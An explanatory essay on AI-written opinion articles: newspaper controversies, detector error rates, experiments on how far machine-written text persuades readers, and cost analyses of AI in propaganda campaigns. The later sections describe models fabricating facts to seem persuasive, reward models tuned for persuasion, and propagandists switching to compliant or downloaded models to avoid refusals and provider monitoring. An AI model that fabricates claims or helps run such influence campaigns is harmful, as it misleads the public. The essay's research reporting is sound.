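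Like a ghostwriter's client, a contributor who uses AI has the final say, but may skip the conversation in which a ghostwriter finds out what the client thinks. Chris Roberts, who teaches journalism ethics at the University of Alabama, told NOTUS that AI raises the question of how much time and thought went into a piece. Druckenmiller's best answer is that he rejected many of the AI's suggestions, which he could hardly have done without knowing what he wanted to say.

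Ghostwriters also consent to the use of their words. Kennedy recalls that nobody minded when Joe Biden used his speechwriters' lines in his campaign for the 1988 presidential nomination, but that Biden had to leave the race after using lines from Neil Kinnock, the British Labour leader. A model can reproduce the work of somebody who never agreed to it. The critic Alex Preston used AI to help write a book review that The New York Times published in January 2026. Kavanagh (2026) recounts in *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review* that it contained phrases and full paragraphs from Christobel Kent's review in The Guardian. A reader noticed the similarities, and Preston said he had made a huge mistake. Op-ed writers who use AI run the same risk.

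Gigot's defence also shifts from one test to a weaker one. He says the question is whether an article "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it, but he then vouches that the op-ed is Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion". A person can sincerely hold an opinion and still sign arguments for it that a model supplied. The difference may be small in this case, because Druckenmiller formed his views on markets over decades and had written for the Journal before.

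Gigot could rely on a relationship of many years with the author, but an editor who receives an article from an unknown economist can't. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Gigot accepts that the episode may tempt some people to submit low-effort AI work, and he says his team will try to catch and reject it. Rejecting such work protects readers from bad articles, but a well-written article with a borrowed argument would be much harder to catch. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some of the Journal's newsroom staff and their union have raised concerns about the precedent.

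### A shortened draft at the Financial Times

Earlier in August, the Financial Times had reacted differently when readers suspected the use of AI in a column on President Trump's tariffs by Ricardo Hausmann, an economics professor at Harvard. Three days after publication, the newspaper added a note at the top of the column, which Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article* reproduces. The note said that AI had condensed a longer draft before Hausmann submitted the column and the newspaper edited it, and that the newspaper's code prohibits the use of AI in the writing process.

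Mediaite found the column hard to follow, with many dashes and short sentences. The editors who published it evidently thought it was readable enough, so that judgment is partly a matter of taste.

If the note is right, a longer draft already contained the argument, and Hausmann probably meets the authorship standard. But a model that shortens a draft may drop the qualifications the author cared about most. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, a model that was supposed to correct only grammar reversed one student's reasoning. An author who has the long draft can compare it with the shortened version, though, which is much easier than checking an argument that started with the model.

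Hausmann may well have relied on AI less than Druckenmiller did, but the Financial Times gave his article the warning note, while the Journal defended Druckenmiller. The Financial Times objected to how the article was written, whereas the Journal considered whose argument it was.

### Jonathan Alpert's essay

Druckenmiller, Schnell and the Financial Times all confirmed some use of AI, but Jonathan Alpert, a psychotherapist, denies using any. On 25 November 2026, The New York Times published his essay arguing against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted Pangram results suggesting that AI had written more than 70% of it. Harrison Dupré (2026), writing for the technology site Futurism in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, got the same result. She also tested several of his other articles from 2026, and Pangram rated more than 90% of their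 text as AI-generated. A handful of them scored 100%.

Alpert told her he had not used AI for the Times essay or any of the others. He said the essay reflected his own ideas and clinical experience and had gone through several rounds of revision with the paper's editors. He had occasionally accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions from his e-mail or word processor. He suspected some of the criticism was political.

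A detector can be reliable enough to estimate how many articles are machine-written and still leave doubt about a particular one. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 guest columns are mostly machine-written, and that a detector catches 27 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it will also flag about one of the 970 human-written columns, so 27 of 28 flags will be right. If the rate is 1%, it will flag about ten human-written columns, and more than a quarter of the flags will be wrong. The low false-positive rates were measured on large collections of text, and the rate for one person's style could be much higher.

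The three big American papers would print about 3,700 guest columns a year at the pace of Albergotti's count. If most are human-written, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean about three false accusations a year.

Alpert's scores are unlikely to be due to chance, because the results were repeated. They could still reflect a systematic error, since a detector that mistakes his style for a machine's would do so repeatedly. Harrison Dupré therefore also tested articles Alpert wrote in the 2010s, including one for the Times in 2012, and Pangram rated them as entirely human. This is evidence against the idea that his style has always confused the detector. Alpert replied that his writing has changed over the years and that many editors have helped shape it. That is possible, but his style would have to have become more like the writing Pangram associates with AI.

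Detectors can also give inconsistent results. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer describes an accusation that AI wrote one section of an essay he says he wrote without it. Pangram rated the section as 100% AI with high confidence, but when he entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, it rated everything as human-written, also with high confidence. A score for an extract therefore deserves less trust than a score for a complete article. This gives Alpert only limited support, because Harrison Dupré tested the complete essay.

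The journalist Kelsey Piper found it strange that anyone could read the essay without noticing it was AI. But she posted this with a Pangram result, so it is hard to treat her impression as separate evidence. The scores are a good reason to question Alpert, but they don't prove his denial false. Drafts or a revision history would be better evidence. Alpert asks whether writers must now spend time documenting their work in case they have to defend it.

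Whether or not Alpert used AI, the essay seems to meet the authorship standard in one sense, since he says that it expresses his views and he defends it in public. He did nothing wrong unless he used AI, in which case he broke the Times' rule for contributors and misled the public about how he wrote the essay, though the opinion could still be his.

### The German deletions

In June 2026, German newspapers removed articles by two politicians and a prominent journalist within about a week. The first was a guest article on the dangers of smartphones for children by Mario Voigt, premier of Thuringia, which the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ) had published in August 2025. The transparency group Frag den Staat ("Ask the State") ran Voigt's speeches and articles through an AI detector and concluded that AI had apparently generated most of the text in many of them. The FAZ deleted the article,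 and Voigt responded evasively, according to von Eisenhart Rothe (2026, *»FAZ« löscht Gastbeitrag von Mario Voigt wegen KI-Verdacht*).

Voigt's article is the only one of the six with a reported accuracy problem. It quoted three scientists, and *Unendlich leer* (Gärtner, 2026) reports that Frag den Staat could not find any of the quotations in the scientists' books or online articles. The article had been online for about ten months by then. Failing to trace any of the quotations is what one would expect if a model had invented them, but it isn't proof, because quotations can also come from lectures or interviews. An author with real sources could settle the matter quickly.

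Voigt defended his use of AI as a normal part of modern communication and said he encouraged his staff to use every modern tool, according to osna.fm's *Top Politicians Defend Use of AI in Speeches and Administration*. Gärtner mocks him, but also remarks that state premiers have always had their staff put together stock phrases for them. Gigot made the same argument about speechwriters. It may excuse the prose, but it wouldn't excuse an invented quotation, which a premier's office would have to correct no matter who wrote it.

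The next case involved Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister. Die Zeit reported that he had apparently had AI write speeches and articles. The business daily Handelsblatt reacted first. Kammer (2026) reports in *FAS nimmt Gastbeitrag von Digitalminister offline* that the FAZ's Sunday paper also took down one of his guest articles on 15 June. The published suspicion was about how he had written the article, not whether it was true.

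Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, a former editor-in-chief of the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel, admitted using AI in his opinion columns. This was harder to defend because he was a journalist. In an apology quoted in DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026), he said he should have made the use of AI clear and therefore not allowed the paper to publish the texts. Tagesspiegel took several of them offline while it investigated, and stopped publishing his columns until further notice. Its editors said authors must always be responsible for the judgement, the weighing of information and the writing itself.

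Casdorff did not disown the opinions, but he no longer defended the columns as his own work. Vera Katzenberger, a media researcher at Leipzig University, told DW that the case was especially serious because readers of a well-known commentator are paying for his judgement. Gigot's rule for his own staff would have led to the same result, so the German editors and the Journal disagree mainly about guest writers.

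Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer, told an AI to write a polemic against the FAZ for deleting Voigt's article. The polemic compared the deletion to an attempt by the "stagecoach-lobby" to ban the car. Döpfner chose the target and the tone, published the text under his own name, and said openly how he had produced it.

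## How far machine-written text changes readers' opinions

Researchers have studied whether machine-written opinion articles change readers' minds mainly through experiments with short political texts. In most of these experiments, people who had just read a machine-written text moved 2 to 7 points towards its view on a scale from 0 to 100.

An op-ed is a fixed text that can't answer a reader's objections. Many of the larger persuasive effects in recent research come from conversations with chatbots, so they don't apply directly to opinion articles.

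### GPT-3 against amateur writers

Bai and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. In the first, they had GPT-3 write 50 messages of about 200 words in favour of a total smoking ban in public places. They gave the same instruction to people who already favoured a ban, and offered $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive one. Other participants rated their support for the ban, read one message picked at random, and rated their support again. The control group read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing.

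The second experiment did the same for a ban on assault weapons. The third tested only machine-written messages, on a carbon tax, a larger child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration. The table gives the persuasive effects in points, with margins of error in brackets.

| Policy | Machine-written message | Human-written message |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) |
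| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) |
| Four other policies | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) | – |

The differences between machine and human text are small enough to be due to chance. But the human writers were amateurs, and a professional columnist might have done better.

Only about 5% of readers in the second experiment guessed that an AI had written their message, whether or not one had. Even so, the machine texts seemed to readers to come from better informed, more logical and less angry authors, while the human authors seemed to tell more vivid stories.

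GPT's messages worked better on people who were already sympathetic. In the first two experiments combined, they moved someone who started at 80 on the scale about 3 points more than someone who started at 20. The human-written messages showed no such pattern. Some of the machine text's effect therefore came from strengthening supporters' views, which matters less to a campaign that needs to win over opponents.

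*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, including those by Bai and Goldstein, that compared models with human persuaders. Across 17,422 participants, the average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. The results varied between studies more than expected by chance, and no single factor, such as the model or the subject, clearly explained the variation. The human persuaders also ranged from amateurs to state propagandists, so the average may not mean much.

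Newer models may have pulled slightly ahead of ordinary writers, as the AI-assisted paragraphs did in Röttger's experiment of June 2026.

### A static message from a newer model

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that used 19 models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants, all British adults, rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

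Two of the experiments also had groups who only read a 200-word message, which is much closer to reading an op-ed. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than its static message did, which the paper describes as 41% more. For GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.60 points, or 52% more. Dividing each gap by its percentage gives the effect of the static message:

2.94 / 0.41 ≈ 7.2 points

3.60 / 0.52 ≈ 6.9 points

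Hackenburg and colleagues also directly report static effects of 6.1 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 figures agree, but the GPT-4o figures don't, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, not the reported 41%. The 41% may be an error or refer to a different baseline. The direct estimate of 6.1 seems more reliable, because the supplementary tables give it with a margin of error, from 4.95 to 7.15. A 200-word article therefore moved readers by about 6 points when GPT-4o wrote it and about 7 when GPT-4.5 did.

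In the GPT-4o experiment, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again a month later. The effect of the static message had halved, from 6.05 points to 3.00. The effect of the conversations had fallen from 8.80 to 3.17, so their advantage had almost disappeared. The margins of error on the later figures are 1 to 1.5 points, so conversation could still have a small lasting advantage. But an article may change opinions a month later almost as much as a conversation does.

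Conversations also contain more text. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot typically wrote 614 to 757 words per conversation, at least three times the length of these static messages. The additional arguments may explain part of conversation's immediate advantage. If so, a 1,000-word op-ed might persuade more than a 200-word message, but none of these experiments tested a full-length article. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that messages designed to make people think through interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their study was much smaller, so it could more easily have missed an advantage of 3 points.

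### Larger models

In an earlier experiment, run in April and May 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages (*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, 2025). They used 24 models, ranging from one with 70 million parameters to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each model wrote three messages on each of ten American policy issues, 720 in all. The 25,982 American participants read a machine-written message, a human-written one or nothing, and then gave their opinion.

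The machine-written messages moved opinion by an average of 5.77 points, with a margin of error from 4.07 to 7.48. Larger models did better, roughly according to this formula:

extra effect = 1.26 × ln(size of larger model / size of smaller model)

Multiplying a model's parameters by ten adds about 2.9 points, so going from 7 billion to 70 billion would add about as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion.

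This formula has diminishing returns but no upper limit. A curve that levels off fitted the data slightly better. It predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, whereas the formula predicts 2.9 points. Only two models were at the top of the range, and their developers had not published the models' sizes, so any prediction for larger models is uncertain.

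Qwen1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 3 Opus. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages, which came from an earlier study that had found them effective.

To find out why model size helped at all, Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on whether it was in readable English, on the assigned topic and on the assigned side. Models that averaged two out of three or less did not persuade readers, while models that came close to three did. After the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference. Message length and emotional or moral language did not predict persuasion either.

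This agrees with the results for GPT-3's propaganda, where most of the shortfall came from two drafts that didn't make the intended point. A short article seems to achieve most of its possible persuasive effect by clearly arguing for the assigned position. The researchers didn't vary the scores at random, so some related quality could be responsible. But GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores, so newer models can't score higher.

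### Training, prompting and personalisation

Larger models were also somewhat more persuasive in conversations. In *The levers of political persuasion*, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training added 1.59 points. Among commercial models, however, the researchers found no reliable effect of size. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o were probably about equally large, yet the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. That exceeds the 3.19 points predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power, so what developers do after the initial training seems to matter more than size.

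Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect. A reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, worked better. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased opinion change by 2.32 points for Llama models but only 0.63 for commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' candidate replies were more alike. The method raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

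The reward model automated what an editor does when choosing among drafts. Political professionals are barely better than chance at predicting which messages will persuade, so a similar system could help rank draft articles, though these experiments didn't test that use.

The prompt also affected how far opinions moved. The researchers compared eight prompts, from a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible to detailed strategies. The most effective was the information prompt, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction. Two techniques well regarded among researchers did worse than the plain instruction. One linked the position to the participant's moral values, and the other, deep canvassing, drew out the participant's views at length before arguing.

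Personalisation had little effect. Giving some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in some cases also details such as age, gender and party, added 0.43 points on average. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that static messages GPT-4 wrote for individual readers were not significantly more persuasive than untargeted ones. An op-ed therefore seems to lose little persuasiveness by being the same for everyone.

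### Facts and accuracy

The information prompt probably worked because it made the models put more facts into their arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims that a fact-checker could verify, and found that prompts that produced more of them were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation with the information prompt, and fewer than ten with other prompts.

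Many of the claims were wrong. The researchers had a model with web search rate 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted those above 50 as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Model and change | Accurate claims before | Accurate claims after |
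|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), information prompt | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 in the second experiment, information prompt | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 in the third experiment, information prompt | 82% | 72% |

The "before" column gives the average for all the other prompts. At 62% accuracy, a conversation with 25 claims contains nine or ten false ones.

The false claims themselves probably did little to persuade. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims than with the ordinary information prompt but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, conversations with more false claims did not persuade more once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model asked for a lot of facts seems to run short of true ones and make up the rest.

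If this also holds for articles, an editor could replace an article's false claims with true ones without making it less persuasive. Deleting the false claims without replacing them might weaken it.

In conversations with the combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation that the researchers expected to work best, the average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The models made about 22 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. These effects are a poor guide to how persuasive an article could be, because an op-ed can contain many facts and be written with a good prompt, but it can't adapt to the reader's replies.

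### Chatbots and campaign videos

It is useful to compare machine-written text with the material political campaigns already pay for. In March 2026 Chen and colleagues published two experiments with 19,145 Americans in total. The first, from August 2025, compared four chatbots with 30- to 60-second videos in which a person argued the campaign's case.

The study measured the share of people who supported the assigned side after the conversation or video. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. Among the chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, 22.4 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, 18.8.

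The comparison on the minimum wage is less reliable. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers used a result from one of their earlier studies. In that study, the video raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 9.7 percentage points, or 5.9 after adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots raised it by more, an average of 13.6 points.

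These results show that chatbots can be more persuasive than short campaign videos when people pay attention to both. The chatbots had several minutes and more than 600 words, while the video had at most one minute. Nobody in the experiment read an article, so the results can't show whether a machine-written op-ed would be more persuasive than an advertisement or an op-ed by a person.

The second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 without a new human comparison. Chen and colleagues took their information prompt, which asks the model for facts, from Hackenburg's experiments. The prompt appeared to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5's effect was 20.4 percentage points with a plain prompt and only 11.0 with the information prompt. Averaged across all the models, the information prompt had no advantage in either experiment. A writer therefore can't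 assume that asking for more evidence will make an article more persuasive, and will have more claims to check.

### Familiar issues and obscure claims

Propaganda articles that GPT-3 wrote from only a basic prompt raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, about three times the 6 or 7 points for later models' messages. This difference does not show that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4.5.

Part of the difference comes from how researchers measured opinion. Goldstein's figure is a change in the share of people who agreed, while Bai and Hackenburg report a change in the average rating. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points, and half of people are above the midpoint. Moving everyone up by 6 points raises that share to about 58%, so the same change looks larger when expressed as a share.

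The rise from 24.4% to 43.5% that Goldstein found works out to a shift of about 0.53 standard deviations, or 16 points, which is still more than twice the effect of the later messages. The remaining difference probably has more to do with the subjects.

Most people know very little about whether Saudi Arabia promised to help pay for a border wall, so a single article may be nearly all the information they have. On gun control, they have heard arguments for years. A simple model treats the new opinion as a weighted average:

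new opinion = (k × old opinion + position of the article) / (k + 1)

Here k is the weight of the reader's existing knowledge relative to one article. Suppose a reader is at 40 on the scale and an article argues for 100. If k is 2, the reader moves 20 points, to 60. If k is 9, the reader moves 6 points, and if k is 19, 3 points. These numbers are invented, but the effect of an article could plausibly differ this much between an obscure claim, a moderately familiar issue and a heated one.

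Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) suggest that people are easier to persuade on less prominent issues. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, a preprint of the single-message study, they reported a fairly small effect on opinions about affirmative action and a much larger one on opinions about privatising veterans' healthcare. The average effect was 5.77 points, with a standard deviation of 2.32 across issues, so the effect on most similar issues would be between about 1 and 10 points.

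Even 5.77 points may be high for a typical political issue. The researchers chose their ten issues partly because earlier work had shown that people could be persuaded on them, and they avoided issues where opinion was already lopsided. Bai's 1.81 points for an assault weapons ban is probably a better guide to issues where most readers have made up their minds.

The claims also differ in kind. Several of Goldstein's theses were statements of fact, which a reader without other information may accept. Whether to ban assault weapons also depends on values, so a reader can believe every fact in an article and still oppose the ban. Op-eds make both kinds of argument, so one about intervention in the bond market may change more general readers' minds than one about guns, even if it is no better written.

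### The limits of survey experiments

Participants in these studies are paid to read the text, whereas many newspaper readers stop after the headline. An effect of 6 points is therefore better understood as the effect on someone who reads to the end. People who choose to read an op-ed on pensions probably also know more about pensions than the average participant, and may already agree with the writer. Both differences would tend to make the effect smaller among an op-ed's actual readers.

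Participants in the conversations were less obliged to pay attention. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but on average they continued for seven. Hackenburg and colleagues still doubt that many people would hold long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot in ordinary life. The experiments also leave out the other articles that compete for the same readers.

Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear, and a message in favour of a smoking ban makes the desired answer fairly obvious. Stafford raised a similar objection to Goldstein's experiment.

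Some results are hard to explain by participants' wish to please. A chatbot that used facts was more than 2 points more persuasive than one told only to be persuasive, although participants could tell equally well which view each chatbot was promoting. Half of the static message's effect remained a month later, when the wish to please should have weakened. Bai and colleagues also cite research that found little sign of this problem in online survey experiments. Politeness may explain some of the immediate effect, but probably not most of it.

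It is better established that the effects fade, but with only two measurements, the researchers can't tell whether the decline continues or stops. If the static message's effect halved every month, less than one point would remain after three months. If the people who forgot the article did so in the first few weeks, most of the 3 points could last. In either case, a writer would probably have to repeat the argument to keep opinion where the article moved it.

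Unrepresentative samples are a smaller concern. Participants in the single-message experiment were disproportionately liberal, Democratic and female, which could have inflated the effects if such people are easier to persuade. Bai's machine-written messages moved strong Democrats about 5 points more than strong Republicans, although this may be because the policies leaned left. *The levers of political persuasion* weighted its British participants to match the census by age, sex and education, which barely changed the main results.

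A larger difference between these texts and a real op-ed is that participants read a short passage without a newspaper's name or a well-known author's name on it. Druckenmiller's criticism of the Treasury secretary carried weight because of his career and his history with Bessent. A famous byline could make the same machine-written paragraphs much more persuasive, or less so among people who dislike the author. The experiments also measured only what people said about a policy, and some who move 6 points on a scale will still vote as they would have before.

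## What cheap text changes in the cost of a campaign

Machine-written articles seem to persuade readers about as well as human-written ones, so their main attraction for an influence campaign is probably their low price. A model can generate an article for a few cents, but paying someone to read each draft before it goes online costs far more.

### The cost of a usable article

A campaign pays to generate and review every draft, including the ones it throws away, but it corrects only the drafts it keeps:

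cost per usable article = (generation cost + wage × review time) / share of drafts usable + wage × correction time

In an illustrative case, a freelancer charges $60 for an article, a little less than the most that Peace Data paid. Generating a draft costs $0.05, and a reviewer paid $20 an hour spends nine minutes on it, which costs $3. We assume for now that the usable drafts need no correction.

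| Share of drafts usable | Cost per usable article |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $61.00 |
| 1 in 8 | $24.40 |
| 1 in 2 | $6.10 |
| 16 in 18 | $3.43 |
| All | $3.05 |

The model costs the same per usable article as the freelancer when about one in twenty of its drafts is usable. Of GPT-3's 18 propaganda drafts, 16 made the intended point. At that rate, a usable article from the model costs about a seventeenth as much as one from the freelancer, and a more reliable model would save at most another 38 cents per article.

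Review makes up 98% of the cost of each draft. If 16 of every 18 drafts are usable, generating the text for free would save less than six cents per usable article, while halving the review time would save $1.69.

Correcting errors can raise the cost of a machine-written article considerably. If a writer spends 90 minutes finding sources for a draft's claims and fixing the ones that are wrong, the cost rises by $30, from $3.43 to $33.43. A propagandist who doesn't mind false claims avoids this expense, and so saves more by using machine-written drafts than someone who needs the article to be accurate.

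Correcting a bad draft is also less worthwhile when most drafts are usable. If a replacement costs $3.43, replacing a draft is cheaper than spending more than about ten minutes repairing it, provided the replacement is unlikely to have the same fault. If only one draft in eight is usable, up to 73 minutes of repairs can be worthwhile.

### Musser's estimates from 2023

Musser (2023), who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied much the same formula to social media posts. His paper, *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, counts light editing as part of the review, so its formula has no separate term for correction.

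He took his figures for human writers from job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda, mainly at the Internet Research Agency. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour. He assumed that people could review posts 2 to 10 times as fast as they could write them, and that generating a post cost 0.06 to 2.4 cents. He then calculated the results for 10,000 random combinations of these values.

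On average, the model broke even when 25% of its posts were usable, with a 95% range from 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, or roughly two-thirds of its writing costs. The range for that saving was $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Generation is so cheap that it can almost be left out. A model then saves money when

share of drafts usable > time to review a draft / time to write one

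If a campaign pays reviewers and writers the same rate, low pay in Russia reduces the saving per post but hardly affects whether there is one. Musser's break-even point is higher than one in twenty because a post takes only a few minutes to write, so reviewing one instead saves proportionally less time than it does for an article, which can take hours to write and minutes to read.

Nearly all the uncertainty in his break-even figure came from the speed of review. He had no data on propagandists, so he took his range of review speeds from studies of programmers who used AI to complete their code. That was reasonable at the time, but checking a line of code is not much like checking a political post.

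### What has changed since

Musser warned that a model might be reliable enough for tweets but not for fake news articles. That concern is out of date, since current models write fluent articles of any ordinary length. A propagandist is now more likely to end up without a usable draft because the model refuses to write it or weakens the claim than because the writing is poor.

How often this happens depends on the model. Of the 17 models that Quelle and colleagues tested, Ministral 14B, made by the French company Mistral, was the most likely to spread propaganda claims, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least likely. Claude Opus 5 passed on a claim intact or made it worse in 13.2% of responses, compared with about 3% for the model it replaced, so newer models are not always more resistant. These tests used social media posts, and a post that repeats a claim isn't necessarily good enough to publish.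 But a campaign can recognise a refusal in seconds and switch to a more compliant model.

Propagandists can run downloaded models without being monitored, which weakens one of the defences Musser studied, in which AI companies monitor their customers and ban propagandists. In CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, his summary for policymakers, he estimated that a 10% chance of detection per post could cancel the $3 million saving if each ban took about an hour of work to evade. But if a downloaded model performed 90% as well as the company's, he found, monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

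Musser concluded that states have little reason to train their own propaganda models. He estimated that spending $4.6 million on training would pay off only after about 410 million posts. His conclusion looks stronger now than in 2023, when he thought companies held most of the best models. The best downloadable models still trail the leading ones by some months, but propaganda doesn't require the best. In Quelle's tests, a Mistral model with only 3 billion parameters complied more than 87% of the time.

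His prices are also old, but that matters least because generation was already a small expense. At the GPT-4 rate he used, generating a 1,000-word article would have cost about eight cents, compared with $3 for review.

The most important assumption is that a person approves every post. Musser also calculated the cost of a fully automated campaign, but thought most propagandists would not choose one. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, found that small models on ordinary hardware could write coherent political messages in the voice of an invented person, and that software could evaluate the messages without human raters. He concludes that both large and small groups could now automate the whole production process.

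### Skipping the review

If 16 of 18 drafts are usable, and a second model can review them as well as a person for another five cents each, a usable article costs about 11 cents. Without review, the 18 drafts cost 90 cents, or less than six cents per usable article, but the campaign also publishes the two that missed the point.

Human review of the 18 drafts would have cost $54 and, at best, kept those two off the site. Skipping review saves money if each bad article does less than $27 of damage. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recommends reporting this kind of threshold alongside any claim that AI saves time. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

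An invented quotation can easily cost a newspaper more than $27, but an article that wanders off the subject may do no damage on a website with invented editors. A mistake does harm the campaign if it exposes it. Musser cites a case from April 2023 in which networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, probably because nobody had read the output first.

Lijo also works out when checking is worth the time. In his model, a reviewer should check a draft only if

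chance of an error > time to find an error / (time lost if it gets through − time to repair it)

Suppose that checking a draft for errors takes five minutes on average and repairing a faulty one takes another ten. If a newspaper loses 600 minutes to each missed error, its editors should check every draft when more than 0.85% are faulty. For a propagandist who loses only 30 minutes, the threshold is 25%. If two drafts in 18 (11%) are faulty, the newspaper should check them all and the propagandist should check none.

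A better model doesn't necessarily reduce published errors at the newspaper. As long as the error rate stays above the threshold, Lijo's ideal reviewer spends less time checking better drafts, and the share of articles published with an error stays the same. People who trust a model too much do worse because they stop checking too early.

Automated reviewers can make that mistake too. Lijo had an AI model check business briefs against company filings. When he told it the true error rate of the model that wrote the briefs, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it the error rate was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs.

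Checking everything greatly reduces the time saved, even with good models. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on office tasks that take professionals an average of seven hours. In one scenario, an expert reviews the model's work, has the model try again if it isn't good enough, and does the task unaided if the model keeps falling short. According to Lijo, OpenAI said when it announced the research that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. With review and rework included, the paper's estimate for GPT-5 was 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Even if every output were perfect, review time would limit the gain to 3.6 times, though that limit doesn't apply to a campaign that publishes without review.

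### Early forecasts of who would gain

Before propagandists had used language models much, researchers tried to predict who would benefit. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in 2021 by Ben Buchanan, Musser and two colleagues, tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 needed little human help to write varied short messages on a theme. In the persuasion test, the share of survey participants opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five GPT-3 messages selected by people.

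Buchanan and his colleagues concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the people in such campaigns but would let them produce far more. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), they thought no existing system could do all the work of the Internet Research Agency. They expected that foreign governments could use the technology, especially technically advanced ones such as China and Russia. Finding enough computing power to train and run such a model would be harder for those governments, but almost certainly possible.

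Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) forecast in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that lower costs would make propagandists more numerous and varied by attracting people who could not previously afford a campaign. Their report grew out of a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. They also expected firms that run campaigns for hire to become more important. Many of these firms also do ordinary marketing, so AI companies would find it hard to deny them access.

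Individuals working alone have already posted machine-written text in public debates. One researcher adapted a freely available model and posted more than 30,000 of its messages on the forum 4chan. A Harvard medical student sent machine-written comments to a public consultation on health insurance in Idaho, as if they came from ordinary citizens. Volunteers could not tell these comments from human ones.

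The cost figures support the idea that small groups have more to gain. Quelle and colleagues cite leaked documents suggesting that Russia's digital influence network has an annual budget of hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if that budget is $200 million, saving $3 million would cut it by only 1.5%. A group with $1,000 for writing could get 16 articles from the freelancer or about 290 from the model.

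Propagandists won't necessarily take the opportunity to save money. Musser points out that a government office whose budget depends on its number of staff may not want to replace them. He also recalls predictions in the 2010s of a wave of Russian deepfake videos, but deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed. At least one propaganda site has adopted language models, however, and it published considerably more articles afterward.

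### Accounts, websites and readers

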